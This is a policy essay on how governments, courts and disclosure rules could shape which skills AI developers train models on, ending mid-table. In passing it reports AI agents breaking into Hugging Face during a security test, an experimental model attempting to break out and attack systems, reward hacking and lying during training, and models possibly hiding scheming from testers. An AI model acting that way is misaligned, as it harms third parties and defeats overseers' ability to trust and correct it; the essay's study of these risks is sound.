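The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026) deals mainly with hacking. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of military networks, then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The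 order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or releasing models.

Even so, the order makes a small attempt to encourage one AI skill, detecting software vulnerabilities. It gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for applicants developing AI that can do this.

Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They would also have to hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Violations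 could cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically target the development of AI models for three years after it took effect. States could still regulate the use of AI. For example, a state could limit how hospitals use a diagnostic model, but it couldn't require developers to include rural medicine in training. Some state laws that require disclosure of training data might also become unenforceable, depending on how courts interpret "development". Congress would take this power over training from the states without using it to set its own priorities.

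Some less prominent parts of the draft come closer to steering training. One would create prizes for AI work in areas including chip design, energy efficiency, border security and the repair of the government's old software. Another would have officials list public datasets to release for AI training, with attention to data that nobody would create without federal money. A third would fund a competition for benchmarks that measure how well AI can automate or augment people's tasks. Developers often train towards benchmarks, so whether these measure automation or help for workers could influence which skills models are trained on.

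OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further than the White House order on testing. Under its proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had the staff and expertise. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation. This would give companies that want to sell to the government a reason to submit to tests, but not a reason to teach their models any particular skill.

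OpenAI makes a partial exception for AI that speeds up AI research. Outside assessors would periodically review a developer's progress towards it, including between releases, and the government would receive their findings. Officials would therefore learn about one capability priority, OpenAI's most prominent goal, while the company was still pursuing it, but they would have no power to tell it to slow down. OpenAI also writes that decisions about the pace of AI should be made through democratic processes rather than by any one company, but it does not extend that principle to the choice of skills.

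### Amodei's proposal to block training

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that same June, Anthropic called for giving the government the power to stop or discourage the release of any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. In November, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would also let the government block risky training.

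The extra step makes sense after the events of the summer, because a power over release comes too late if a model attacks other computers while its developer is still training or testing it. Of the American proposals discussed here, this one would most clearly let a public body stop a developer from training a model. But it would only let officials forbid training, so they could halt a training run that looked likely to produce a model dangerously good at hacking and still have no say over whether the company used the freed computing power for medicine or for advertising.

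Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. If a developer produced a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would leave about three months to use each one for research before its successor arrived. Skill at AI research would then be less valuable to the developer, who might give it less weight in training.

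Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often so established companies can keep out newcomers.

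Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His concern is reasonable if the threshold is fixed. If a training run of that size cost $40 million today and the price halved every two years, it would cost $5 million in six years. Small companies would then face rules that Congress had designed for large ones. A threshold that rises over time, or one based on revenue like that in the draft act, would mostly solve this problem.

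The broader charge is harder to settle. Anthropic can afford inspectors more easily than a start-up can. Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to giving a leading company so much influence over how the industry is governed. But Amodei opposes some protections that a company seeking capture would want. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies that follow the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A self-interested company could support rules that are also good for the public, so the details of the rules deserve more attention than the company's motive.

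### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can act without waiting for Congress. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

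A court fits Bovens's definition of a forum better than any customer or partnership does. It can demand documents, question witnesses under oath, reach a judgement and impose a penalty. But it usually gets involved after something has gone wrong. OpenAI had chosen the training environments for those agents long before anybody filed a complaint.

Those choices could still come up in the case. To show that the attack was foreseeable, California's lawyers may want to know what the agents' training had rewarded and whether staff had seen warning signs. They have reason to ask, because a model that Anthropic trained on 80 faulty environments in an experiment tried to break out and attack other systems. If a judge found that careless training had contributed to the break-in, other developers would have a financial reason to check their own environments. The judge might also be able to order OpenAI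 to change how it trains agents for security work.

OpenAI could reply that the test's isolation was what failed, and that an agent trained for security work will naturally be good at breaking into systems. If the court accepted that, the case would be about containment and might never address training. A settlement could also end the case before anyone explained much in public.

Courts are unlikely to consider the skills a developer neglected. A tenant who loses her home because no developer trained a model to help her has no claim against any of them, whereas the owner of a hacked computer can identify a loss and the company that caused it. Lawsuits can therefore make some training more expensive, but people can't use them to ask for different training.

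### Whether elected governments should set the priorities

Elected governments have a good claim to set priorities because they answer to voters who buy nothing from AI companies, such as a clerk whose job a model learns to do. Legislatures also decide every year how much public money should go to cancer research or defence, and few people think laboratories should decide this alone. The public could debate the priorities a government set and vote out the people responsible, whereas the head of post-training at a private company can change the mix of skills a model is trained on without telling anyone outside.

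That argument applies best to decisions that legislators make in public. Hegseth's contract terms and the White House order came from the executive branch, and neither required a vote in Congress. Energy Department officials wrote the Genesis list. These officials all work for an elected president, but a voter who disliked one of the list's 26 items could do very little about it.

Secrecy makes this worse. The White House order provides for a classified test, so citizens can't judge whether it measures the right things. Governments have good reason to keep the questions secret, because a public test of hacking ability might help hackers, but they can still publish which skills they test and how much they spend. The Genesis list is evidence that a department with many secrets can publish its priorities.

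Government influence also has a military bias. The order has the NSA decide which models are covered, and the Genesis Mission draws on data and experiments from the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Security agencies have large budgets and urgent problems, so developers would probably pay more attention to them than to a ministry that wanted better tools for social workers. OpenAI would give the evaluations to CAISI, a civilian body, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out. That would reduce the bias but not remove it, because a civilian evaluator would still look mostly for security threats.

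Industry could also capture whatever agency does the measuring. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) argues that benchmarks may matter more than the law that refers to them. Under the blueprint, CAISI would work with developers to write the tests for progress in AI research, and would rely partly on their measurements. Khan concludes that a neutral law resting on benchmarks written by industry is "in effect, an industry regime". The same could happen with skills that a government wants to encourage. If a developer helped to write the official test of medical ability, the test might favour the kind of medicine its model was already good at.

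Khan proposes letting companies contribute while a public body publishes its methods and has the final word. She also suggests that government staff could assess the models directly, since there are only about five frontier developers. Companies would then not be paying their own auditors, but the government would need people who understand the technology, and many would have to come from the companies. Khan therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between government and the companies.

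Limited expertise is a serious problem for any government that wants to supervise training. The draft act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a day in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because testing a model costs far less than training one, and Khan thinks the shortage of skilled staff will be a greater constraint than computing power. But an agency of that size couldn't review every environment at every developer, since Anthropic struggled to keep up with reviewing its own.

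Setting priorities requires less technical knowledge than supervising training. A legislature can decide that help for tenants is worth $40 million of public money without knowing how to train a model or fix the grader that scores its answers. It would need experts to check whether the resulting model was any good, as it does when it pays for a bridge. The objection that officials lack expertise therefore applies much more strongly to those who want to manage the mix of training tasks than to those who want to pay for part of it.

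The Pentagon dispute, in which Judge Lin found that the government had punished a company largely for its criticism, suggests another danger. Officials with power over every training run could reward friendly developers, or press companies to weaken skills that help journalists and political opponents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence, and R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacked it as a plan for comprehensive government control over AI. Even a reader who rejects that description could worry about how a vindictive administration would use such control.

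These dangers are smaller when governments add to the mix of skills than when they control it. If a legislature funds a skill that the market neglects, and publishes the amount and the test, a developer can decline the money and voters can see what it bought. A power to block training is easier to abuse, so it needs a narrow legal definition of the danger and a quick appeal to a court. In both cases, companies would still decide the rest of the mix.

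## What developers disclose now

A legislature that wanted to pay for a neglected skill would first need to know which skills developers neglect. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the mix of environments they train their models on, and no law in Europe or the United States clearly requires them to. Outsiders can learn some of this from European filings, the companies' own safety documents and occasional leaks. A few developers of open models publish far more.

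### The European summary of training content

Since August 2025, companies that release a general-purpose AI model in the European Union have had to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the required form, which covers every stage of training, including post-training. The Commission wrote it mainly for people with legal rights to protect, such as novelists who suspect that a developer copied their books. It also meant the form to help researchers and competing businesses, but its listed purposes don't include showing which skills a developer prioritized.

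It is unclear whether a training environment counts as "content". The form has sections for datasets, websites, user data and AI-generated data, but none for software that a model acts in. In the earlier example of the simulated investment fund, the task instructions written by accountants and any real invoices stored in the environment are human-made data. If an AI judge scores the attempts, its feedback probably belongs under synthetic data, where the Commission mentions AI feedback through reinforcement learning. The accounting program and any grader written as ordinary code have no obvious place on the form. The model's own attempts are also hard to place, because the synthetic data section covers the outputs of "another AI model".

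The notice does not settle whether the summary should include the programs a model practises on. The Commission says the summary should cover all sources and types of data, which favours including everything the model reads while it practises. A developer could reply that a program is training equipment, like a computer chip, and need not be listed as content.

A developer could describe every environment and still leave out the mix. Under paragraph 22 of the notice, developers need not disclose the exact mix and composition of their sources. They only have to choose one of three very broad size ranges for each medium, such as text or video. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

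Environments also add almost nothing to a size measured in tokens. Suppose a developer trains on 20 trillion tokens of text and 50,000 tasks, with an average of 2,000 tokens of instructions and files per task. The tasks total 100 million tokens, or 0.0005% of the text, even if practising them takes a fifth of the computing power. The developer could replace every biology task with a hacking task and still tick the same box.

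Developers can also keep their vendors anonymous. Under paragraph 19, a developer that obtains a private dataset from a third party has to name it only if the public already knows about it, and otherwise can give a general description. A developer doesn't have to name a free public dataset either, unless it makes up more than 3% of the public data the developer used in that medium. A collection of coding tasks such as SWE-rebench would almost never reach that share if the public data included a copy of the web.

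The Commission defends these limits as a balance between transparency and trade secrets. The AI Act says the summary should be "generally comprehensive" instead of technically detailed. Open Future, a European group that campaigns for openness in technology, had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the coverage of post-training but complains that the Commission watered down the detail. Exact figures would have helped show the training mix only if the Commission had also chosen a better unit than tokens.

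### What OpenAI filed for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little the form can reveal about a frontier model. OpenAI ticked the highest size range for text, images, audio and video. Asked about private datasets from third parties, it named none and wrote that it had worked with partners to obtain data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

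The most useful answer is under "other sources", where OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data to help its models improve on many kinds of task, and that experienced professionals helped it create data representing real knowledge work. It also generates synthetic data for subjects where specialised material is scarce, including examples for reasoning, coding and safety. A reader can conclude that office work was a capability priority and that OpenAI paid outsiders to help with it. The summary doesn't identify the professions or vendors, give the number of tasks, or mention environments.

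OpenAI also states that the summary applies to all later releases in the same model's lifecycle. The Commission requires an update every six months if a developer trains the model on additional data that changes the summary, or sooner if the change is significant. But OpenAI's answers are so general that they could all remain true even if the company changed its priorities a great deal.

### Enforcement since August 2026

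Developers were slow to publish summaries of their models' training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found five summaries by January 12, 2026, none of them from a major developer. In March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published any.

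The threat of enforcement seems to have helped get summaries published. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on August 2, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, though both models had already been released. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 summaries by August 7, as they reported in the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Their running list, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80. They could find no summary for another 46 models that they think should have one.

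The Dublin researchers grade each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

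In August the researchers complained that summaries were hard to find and full of evasive wording, such as a statement that a company "may" filter out illegal material. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for the most important ones. These faults are serious for a novelist whose books may have been used in training. But the researchers grade answers to the Commission's questions, so a developer could earn an A+ without disclosing any part of its environment mix.

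The AI Office is investigating compliance, according to a report by the news site Euractiv, cited by the AI Accountability Lab. The office can demand corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with developers. A researcher who knew that a summary left out a large purchase of tasks could report the omission through this channel, though the office would have to decide whether those tasks were "content".

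Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that laws requiring developers to disclose their training data often fail to achieve their aims. They compare such laws to nutrition labels and think policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The Commission decided not to ask developers to disclose the environment mix at all.

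### What European regulators can find out in private

The AI Office can learn much more than the public. Annex XI of the AI Act lists technical documents that developers must keep and give the office on request. In these documents, a developer must describe its training methods, its main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is "designed to optimise for", and how it obtained and selected its data.

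The phrase about optimisation suits reinforcement learning well, because a developer optimises the model for the scores its graders give. A full answer would therefore describe the graders and how much each kind of task counted. An official could reasonably ask why one kind of task made up 30% of attempts and another 2%. But Annex XI doesn't mention environments or task shares, and a developer might answer with only a sentence about helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The office could reject that answer and use its separate powers to request more information.

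In Bovens's terms, the AI Office is the closest thing to a forum for this decision, because it can question a developer, judge the answers and impose a fine. But it would judge them against the AI Act, which deals with legal rights and risks, so a developer that neglected to train its model to help tenants would have broken no rule. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, by which time the developer has finished most of the training. And because the documents are confidential, the clerk whose job the model learned to do would never see the developer's explanation.

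### California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 2013 comes closer than any other American state law to covering environments. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used, including roughly how many data points these contain and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the datasets. Developers must also describe how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose. The law defines training to include fine-tuning and testing.

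Under that law, a vendor's 400 loan tasks could well count as a purchased dataset for teaching a model loan paperwork. An honest summary would then cover them, at least in general terms. But the law doesn't define "dataset", so a developer could again argue that an environment is software. The law also lets developers give numbers in ranges, doesn't require proportions, and sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

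California's Senate Bill 53, also in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. Large developers must publish their plans for managing those risks and, with each new model, a report on its intended uses and the results of their risk assessments. The law mentions reinforcement learning only in the rule for measuring a model's size, which counts the computing power spent on it towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer therefore has to add up the compute it used for reinforcement learning to know whether the law applies, but it doesn't have to publish the breakdown.

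New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments since the signing have brought it closer to the Californian law, and it too requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither safety law would require a developer to disclose that it had trained a model on medicine before accounting. Of the three state laws, only Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to disclose what they used for training, and the draft Great American AI Act described earlier might also suspend that law if Congress passed it.

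### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Companies can also disclose more than the law requires, and since 2023 researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and what happens after its release. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, from public documents, and used an AI agent to help search for anything they had missed. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then challenge the scores.

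The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers had made the test harder. They wrote 55 new questions and kept only nine unchanged. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Still, disclosure probably did decline, since some companies had stopped publishing facts they used to publish. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The share of contacted companies willing to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

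Training data was one of the subjects on which companies scored worst. On average, they earned 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired the data and 15% for describing its properties, such as its size and the topics it covered. OpenAI and Anthropic earned no points for describing its properties. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness, but disclosure is possible, since IBM earned every point in both areas.

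Three of the index's questions come close to the environment mix:

- The researchers asked which capabilities a company had specifically optimised for during post-training, and seven of the 13 disclosed them. A plain list such as "coding, mathematics and tool use" can earn the point, without any indication of which came first.
- They asked how a company divides its computing power among the teams working on a model. DeepSeek was one of the few to answer.
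- They asked what the model cost. IBM estimated $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments.

IBM's figure gives its total spending on post-training but not how it divided that money between skills. None of the index's 100 questions covers environments or their shares, so IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, doesn't show that it has disclosed its mix.

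### System cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, including about 40 on the results of capability tests. It covers the training data in about half a page, describing it as "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. A single sentence on post-training says that Anthropic aimed to make the model behave in line with the values in its constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act.

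Anthropic used to be slightly more specific about its sources. For Claude 4, released in 2025, it listed data-labelling services, paid contractors, users who had agreed to share their data, and its own staff, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The newer card mentions crowd workers in a separate passage, but only for comparing answers and for safety work. It doesn't disclose that Anthropic buys environments from vendors.

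In the card, Anthropic discloses much more about how the model misbehaved in its training environments than about what those environments were for. Its review of training takes up about seven pages, with sections on the model's awareness of graders, its computer-use environments, and reward hacking and lying during reinforcement learning.

The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs. OpenAI says it trained the model on "diverse datasets" and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. It doesn't name any subject the model practised. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes better alignment partly to changes in its grading, but doesn't describe those changes.

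OpenAI's advertising was more informative. At the model's launch, the company promoted "targeted training for professional environments" alongside advances in computer use, as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI directly stated a capability priority, but it did so to attract business customers and didn't say how much of this training it did. Companies also have no commercial reason to announce the skills they left out.

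Google's documents follow the same pattern. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, in which Google lists data from its business operations and workforce, as well as synthetic data. These categories are based on who produced the data, so the list would be equally accurate if Google had trained the model mostly on spreadsheets or mostly on medicine.

### Developers that publish their tasks

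Some developers of open-weight models have shown that publishing a mix is possible. DeepSeek's technical report for V3.2, released in December 2025, includes a table of the tasks on which the model practised as an agent, meaning that it used tools and took several steps. The first, second, fourth and fifth columns below come from that table, and the shares follow from the counts:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Share | Setting | Source of the instructions |
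|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | 59.0% | Real | AI-generated |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | 28.9% | Real | Existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | 6.9% | Real | Existing material |
| General planning and tool use | 4,417 | 5.2% | Simulated | AI-generated |
| Total | 85,267 | 100% | | |

DeepSeek also explains how it made the last group. An AI agent built simulated environments, such as one for planning a trip within a budget, and wrote the tools, tasks and graders for them. The company kept only tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

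This table shows that DeepSeek created twice as many search tasks as coding tasks, so a journalist could ask the company why. No outsider can ask OpenAI an equally precise question. But the table omits the mathematics and general reasoning problems that DeepSeek also used in reinforcement learning, and it doesn't give the number of attempts or the amount of compute for each group. Coding may well have taken up more of the training than search, even though it had fewer tasks.

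Existing measures also capture this kind of openness poorly, as DeepSeek's record shows. The company scored 32 in the transparency index for an earlier model, and its European summary for V4 has some of the lowest grades on the Dublin list. A developer would not score higher on either measure for publishing a table like the one DeepSeek published for V3.2.

Other developers release the actual training tasks, so anyone can count them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, published the reinforcement learning data for its Olmo 3 models in November 2025, with roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, following instructions and general conversation. Prime Intellect, a start-up that rents out computing power, trained INTELLECT-3 on environments for mathematics, code, science, logic, research and software engineering, and put them on a public site for others to reuse.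 NVIDIA released its Nemotron 3 models with training data, environments and the software to run those environments.

Outsiders who have the tasks can look for faulty graders, check whether medical tasks reward one style of medicine, and train another model on the same material to see what it learns. They would still need the developer's training settings to know how often the model attempted each task, which is why it helps that Ai2 also releases its training code.

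These developers have reasons to publish that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. Ai2 exists to do open research. NVIDIA sells chips, so it gains when other companies train more models. Prime Intellect wants customers to build and run environments on its service. A company that earns its money from having the best closed model could lose part of its lead by showing competitors which tasks worked. That is a good argument against releasing the tasks, but a weaker one against publishing roughly what share of training went to each kind of work. A competitor that learned, for example, that 30% of a developer's training went to office work would still have to build the environments.

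### What leaks and contractors have revealed

Some of the most specific information about closed models has come from people outside the companies. In 2025 a spreadsheet leaked from Surge AI, a data-labelling firm whose workers wrote prompts and answers for training Claude with human feedback. According to *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* in Tom's Guide, the workers could use more than 120 approved websites, including those of Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic and Harvard. They had to avoid more than 50 others, including the New York Times, Reddit and Stanford. Tom's Guide suspects copyright was the reason for the bans.

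The list suggests that the workers covered finance and medicine, but it doesn't show how much of either, because an approved website might have supplied 10,000 answers or none. The list also concerns human feedback on written answers, which is a different part of post-training from practice in a simulated workplace.

News reports about contractors have come closer than developers' own disclosures to revealing which skills a developer prioritizes. Bloomberg News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models for a project called Mercury, which covered junior bankers' tasks. In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had also asked contractors to upload real work from their current or past jobs, which suggests how it gets material for realistic office tasks. Almost a year after the Bloomberg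 report, OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra referred only to "experienced professionals" and "real-world knowledge work".

Most of what outsiders know about spending on environments comes from similar sources, including The Information's report on Anthropic's plans. The former vendor employee who posted on X gave more detail about environment quality than any system card does. Such accounts are hard to check, and people who have signed confidentiality agreements take a risk by talking.

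What leaks also depends on whom a developer hires. A project that needs 100 bankers is hard to keep secret because some of them will talk to reporters. A few researchers who build tasks for their own employer are much less likely to talk. Leaks therefore probably make the environments that developers buy look more important than they are.

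## Proposals for disclosing the environment mix

Regular disclosures from developers would give a fuller picture of the environment mix than leaks do. But no law clearly requires developers to publish it, so anyone who wants to see it has to explain why outsiders are entitled to. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make parts of training visible to outsiders, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to show some parts to outside assessors. Nearly all of these efforts aim to find out whether a model is dangerous, rather than which skills its developer chose.

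### The argument for disclosure

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The environment mix shapes which skills a model gains.
2. Those skills affect people outside the company.
3. These people can't question a choice they can't see.
4. Developers therefore owe them some account of the mix.

The environment mix isn't the only thing that shapes a model's skills. A model learns nothing from tasks it always fails, and it can gain skills as a by-product of other training, as Claude Mythos Preview did with hacking. A reader who saw only the mix could miss both effects, so a useful disclosure would also need to include test results.

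Disclosing the environment mix could be useful even if anyone could test the finished model. A test can show that a model is worse at housing law than at accounting without showing why. The developer might have tried to teach housing law and failed, or it might never have tried. A tenants' group that knew which had happened would know whether to offer better tasks or ask the developer to change its priorities.

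The second premise is hard to deny, but it may justify disclosure too broadly. A supermarket that stops selling a farmer's cheese affects the farmer, but few people think it owes him a breakdown of its shelf space. Frontier AI differs in scale, because a few developers make choices that affect many occupations at once. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that AI systems will become basic infrastructure and make millions of consequential decisions a day, which gives the public an interest in how companies trained them. The case for disclosure is much weaker if models remain one useful product among many.

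The third premise is slightly too strong. People can already question OpenAI's goal of building an automated researcher, because the company announced it, but without figures they can't tell whether the answer they get is good. Figures may not help much, though. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "impact gap" between what companies disclose and actual changes in company behaviour or public understanding. A clerk whose job a model is being trained to do will probably never read a table of compute shares, but her union, a journalist or the staff of a legislative committee might.

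Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that people have a right to question choices that seriously affect them. Anyone who believes that a company answers only to its owners and the law will reject this. The companies have accepted part of it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to be open about how they manage risks unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". That promise doesn't cover the choice of harmless skills, but it suggests a sensible test for disclosing the mix, which is whether the public benefit of each detail justifies the harm to the company. The conclusion also requires only "some account", so a rough public summary might satisfy it, with the details going to someone who can keep them confidential.

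### What developers could share, and when

The Seoul promise also covers risks that companies assess before and during training. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests how this could work. Before a large training run, a company could announce the expected dates, the planned computing power, a description of the pre-training data and the abilities it expects the model to have. It would give governments the more sensitive details, such as how it protects the model from theft. Outsiders could later compare the company's predictions with the results.

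Belfield expects the paperwork to cost a small fraction of what the training run does, because the company will already have the information. The same is probably true of the environment mix. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes training software that drew tasks from different domains with probabilities the developer had set beforehand. For a model trained this way, the developer could disclose the planned mix by number of tasks by copying a short list of settings into a document.

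Belfield's list does not include environments. A company could follow it by disclosing that its pre-training data included genetic sequences, without mentioning that the model later practised laboratory work. Disclosing the model's expected abilities would come closer to revealing the company's priorities, but Belfield is mainly interested in whether those abilities approach a danger threshold.

Advance notice would be most valuable to people who need time to prepare, and Belfield mentions schools, job centres and retraining providers. Suppose a developer announced in January that a model due in September would spend a quarter of its practice on office work. A college that trains bookkeepers would have eight months to adjust its courses. But competitors would get the same notice, and the developer might change its plans before the release.

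AI safety researchers have also called on companies to disclose whether and how they train on a model's chain of thought, or written reasoning. A yes-or-no answer could mislead. A developer that never scored the reasoning directly could truthfully deny putting direct pressure on it, even if it started training with examples of tidy reasoning and revised them until worrying thoughts stopped appearing. The developer would therefore have to disclose its method, or an independent evaluator would have to read a description of the method and publish a conclusion. Outsiders would then learn something about what graders reward, but not whether the model was trained on tasks in medicine or accounting.

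Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) asks for access to environments by name. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. It argues that a model might show signs of scheming halfway through training and hide them by the end, so testers who see only the finished model could miss them. It proposes three kinds of assessment:

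- In a checkpoint evaluation, outsiders test versions of the model saved during training.
- In a data inspection, they examine the environments, the graders and the model's attempts.
- In a process review, they read a log of what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response.

The log would be especially useful for understanding the mix. It would record when the developer repaired an environment or added tasks, and what prompted the change. Apollo wants this record because a developer that keeps fixing bad behaviour may end up with a model that has only learned to look good. It would also help a board or regulator find out why, for example, practice on medical tasks had halved since the original plan.

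Disclosing the mix on a fixed schedule avoids two problems with disclosing it at each major release, when system cards come out. Companies are usually in a hurry to release, so staff would have to rush the disclosure to avoid delaying the product. Developers also use models internally for weeks or months before release, and they may never release some of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and Apollo suggests that early assessments should not depend on release dates at all. However, a quarterly report can be up to three months out of date, which matters more as AI development speeds up.

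The most sweeping proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, relying on "total research transparency." Planned Obsolescence explains that this means, roughly, that everyone could see whatever a company's AI researchers can see and run any experiment they can run. Model weights and customer data would stay secret. Environments would be open along with the rest of the research, so they would not need a special rule.

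With this much access, outsiders wouldn't need to know in advance which information would matter. They could also look for hidden loyalties that a company had trained into its model, which a table of compute shares wouldn't show. But the plan would eliminate nearly all of the companies' trade secrets and give up a large part of America's lead over China. The METR staff member who praises it calls it "a very tall order" and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. The argument for disclosing the mix doesn't depend on this much access, since a tenants' group could ask why a company's model was never trained on housing law tasks without seeing the training code.

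The proposals differ in who would see the information and in how directly they cover environments:

| Proposal | Who would see the information | When | Are environments named? |
|---|---|---|---|
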